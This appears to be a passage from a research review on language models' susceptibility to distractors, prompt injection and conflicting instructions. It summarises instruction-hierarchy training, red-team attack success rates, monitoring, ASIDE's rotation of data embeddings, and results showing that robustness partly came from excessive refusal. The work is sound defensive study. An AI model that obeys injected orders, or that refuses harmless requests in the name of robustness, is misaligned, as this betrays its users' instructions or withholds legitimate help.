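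Another set of questions imitated famous puzzles. One question gave the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and started on its usual solution instead of answering "1". Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise and so weakened the trained habit of solving it the usual way.

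Worked examples removed some of the harm from longer reasoning. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their lifestyles, longer reasoning made it rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 examples of students and their grades in the prompt largely prevented this shift. The examples showed which information mattered, so the problem may have been poor judgement of relevance rather than a failure to suppress a prepotent response.

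Lee and colleagues later reported the same decline on their own benchmark, but in part of their evidence, distractors similar to the question may have caused both the longer traces and the errors. They also ran the counting questions on a small Qwen3 model and found that it attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly.

Longer reasoning can do harm even without a distractor. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, and it often led to more invented facts, largely because the models attempted more questions. A study of distractors therefore also needs to vary the length of reasoning on the same questions with the distractors removed.

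### Training on the instruction hierarchy

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicts between instructions. Their hierarchy has a separate role for the developer, between the system prompt and the user. It starts with the set of all possible answers, B₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy role i, then:

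Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the system prompt requires JSON (a structured data format), the user asks for the word "kiwi", and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model should write JSON that contains "kiwi" and ignore the web page's instruction. Irrelevant sentences and outdated values give no instructions, so they don't narrow the set of acceptable answers, and a rule about which instructions take priority doesn't cover them. If the model also got better at handling them, that would be evidence of transfer.

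The training used four kinds of task:

- **Single constraint:** follow one rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret.
- **Multiple constraints:** follow two to six such rules at once.
- **Input-conditioned:** extract something from a message and report it in a fixed format.
- **Anti-overrefusal:** carry out a harmless request that looks forbidden.

A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the model in training, and revised them to make that model fail. A program checked every answer. The researchers kept the tasks simple so that failures would come from the conflict rather than the tasks' difficulty.

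| Score (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user, in conversations | 84 | 95 |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 76 | 91 |
| TensorTrust, no conflict | 91 | 90 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83 | 83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 93 | 94 |
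| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

General improvement probably does not explain these gains, since scores in science and mathematics barely changed and the chat score fell. The TensorTrust results are even better evidence, because training raised the score when the higher-ranking instruction conflicted with the user's but hardly changed it when there was no conflict. However, Guo and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on tasks without conflicts, so it is unclear how much of the gain required practice on conflicts.

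The internal test uses a fixed collection of attacks, so the model's perfect score on it doesn't mean that the model is immune. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained model, despite making more attempts per task against it. Adding a monitor that checked each answer reduced the success rate against the trained model to 7.1 per cent.

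Leaving out the anti-overrefusal tasks raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but cut the helpfulness score from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. Without those tasks, part of the model's apparent robustness came from refusing too much. A model trained to ignore distractors could have a similar problem if it learned to ignore evidence along with irrelevant text.

The gains carried over from simple rules to planted orders, which suggests that these failures have something in common. But the reported tests didn't include plain irrelevant text, long contexts, outdated values or Stroop trials. The score on one test, "Distractors" from the RealGuardrails benchmark, rose from 88 to 95 per cent. However, Guo and colleagues describe that benchmark as a test of conflicts between system prompt and user, so the gain is not evidence about text without instructions. One of the training tasks,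 finding the latest city name in a message, resembles retrieving a current value. It would be easy to check whether practice on it also helps with long streams of updates.

Reminders may correct the same problem as this training. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the conflicting text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly weakened its other abilities. After training, such measures added little robustness and weakened its other abilities more, and some made the model less robust. We would expect this if both remedies strengthened the influence of the same instruction, but the trained model also had less room to improve.

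Tests of other training methods are similarly narrow. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on pairs of conflicting text-processing tasks and tests whether the training transfers to parts of four other benchmarks of rules and instruction conflicts. It also describes FocalLoRA, which trains only the attention heads that respond to such conflicts. Testing a model trained this way on prompts that contain irrelevant text would show whether improving those heads also helps with distractors.

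### Marking data inside the model

Training on the hierarchy leaves the model's design unchanged, but *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how instructions and data enter the model. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the standard design, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page, so the model has to infer from context whether it belongs to an instruction.

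ASIDE splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and, if the token is part of the data, rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

For example, the pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so by this measure a word in the data has no similarity to the same word in an instruction. Words within the data keep the same relations to each other. Software outside the model decides which tokens are data, so the text of an email can't change its label from data to instruction.

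The study has a control that most others lack. Zverev and colleagues trained standard and ASIDE versions of six base models on the same set of about 51,800 ordinary examples, which contained no deliberate attacks. The standard versions also received special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was data. Any consistent difference between the two versions should therefore come from ASIDE's rotation.

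One test put an unrelated instruction either with the real instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first position but not in the second. A model that failed to recognise the instruction could not score well on this test, though it could on DistractionIF. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points.

It also reduced the average success rate of planted orders on all four injection tests, from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one and from 45 to 36 per cent on another. The second average is misleading, because four of the six models changed by less than 5 points. Most of that drop came from Qwen3 8B, whose standard version's results varied widely between training runs.

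To check that the rotation mattered, the researchers gave the tokens of an injected order the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else. The model then followed the order almost twice as often. This supports the idea that models obey injected text partly because they mistake its source.

Better information about the source of text did not always prevent prompt injection. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data as early as the first layer. Yet on one injection test, 41 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 43 per cent for the standard version. At least some of these failures must come from how the model uses this information, as with the lures in the N-back task.

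Of the four sources of pull, ASIDE directly addresses only text that looks like an instruction. The brother's age and the price of the pens are both data, so the rotation doesn't help the model choose between them. The same is true of the old and new door codes. In a Stroop task given as text, the word and its colour label would usually both be data too. ASIDE could help indirectly when a model mistakes a distractor for a request, as when models in *Lost in the Noise* answered the last message of an irrelevant chat. Zverev and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts, and none of the tests they describe measured this indirect benefit.

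### Which combinations are missing?

Most of the remedies described earlier have been tried on only one kind of failure. Kariyappa and Suh tested self-monitoring on conflicts between instructions, and Su and colleagues tested their training on stray instructions and on ordinary instruction following. Lee and colleagues tested their reward for finding useful text only on irrelevant text, and *The Intrusion Pathway* tested its masking of heads only on irrelevant text too. Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt format designed for searching long texts. With hard negatives, it raised the ordinary average by about 1 point in two models and 6 in the third.

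A dash in the table means that none of the studies discussed here tested the combination.

| Remedy | Trained habits | Irrelevant text | Stray or planted instructions | Outdated values | Rules from a higher role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Mostly helps | Mixed | Mixed | Rarely helps | – |
| Warnings and other prompts | Little help | Small gains | Effect on answers unclear | Little help | Large gain |
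| Self-monitoring | – | – | – | – | Large gain |
| Training on the hierarchy | – | – | Helps | – | Helps |
| Rotating data tokens | – | – | Helps on average | – | Helps on some tests |
| Reward for finding useful text | – | Helps slightly | – | – | – |
| Training on stray instructions | – | – | Helps | – | – |
| Masking ten heads | – | Recovers about half the loss | – | – | – |

No results are available for any of the training methods on trained habits or outdated values. Writing code could help with outdated values as well as coloured words, since a short program can keep the last value of each key. But code lets the model avoid the conflict in both cases, so we would learn little from its success about whether the failures share a weakness.

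Two recent methods train models on more than one kind of difficulty. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) adds up to three competing instructions and three irrelevant blocks of data to each example, and uses a separate marker to identify the instruction to carry out. *LongTraceRL* (2026) fills long contexts with documents that a search agent found but did not cite, starting with those it had opened and read. Combined training may be practical for developers, but it can't show whether a remedy for one difficulty helps with another, because the model practises on every kind of difficulty the training is meant to address.

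A better test would train four copies of an open model separately. One would learn to resist injected orders, another to ignore irrelevant sentences, and a third to report the latest of many values. The fourth would practise the same tasks without competing content. Researchers would measure interference in all four copies on every task, including one with redefined words, which none had practised. The IH-Challenge training data and the ASIDE code are public, so parts of this experiment need little new material.

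Outdated values would be the most informative test of transfer, because they contain no order to reject and because, in people, the ability to resist them was unrelated to the ability to resist habits or distractors. If training against injected orders reduced errors on outdated values more than the fourth copy's training did, and the model still followed genuine updates, the result would be hard to explain without a shared weakness.
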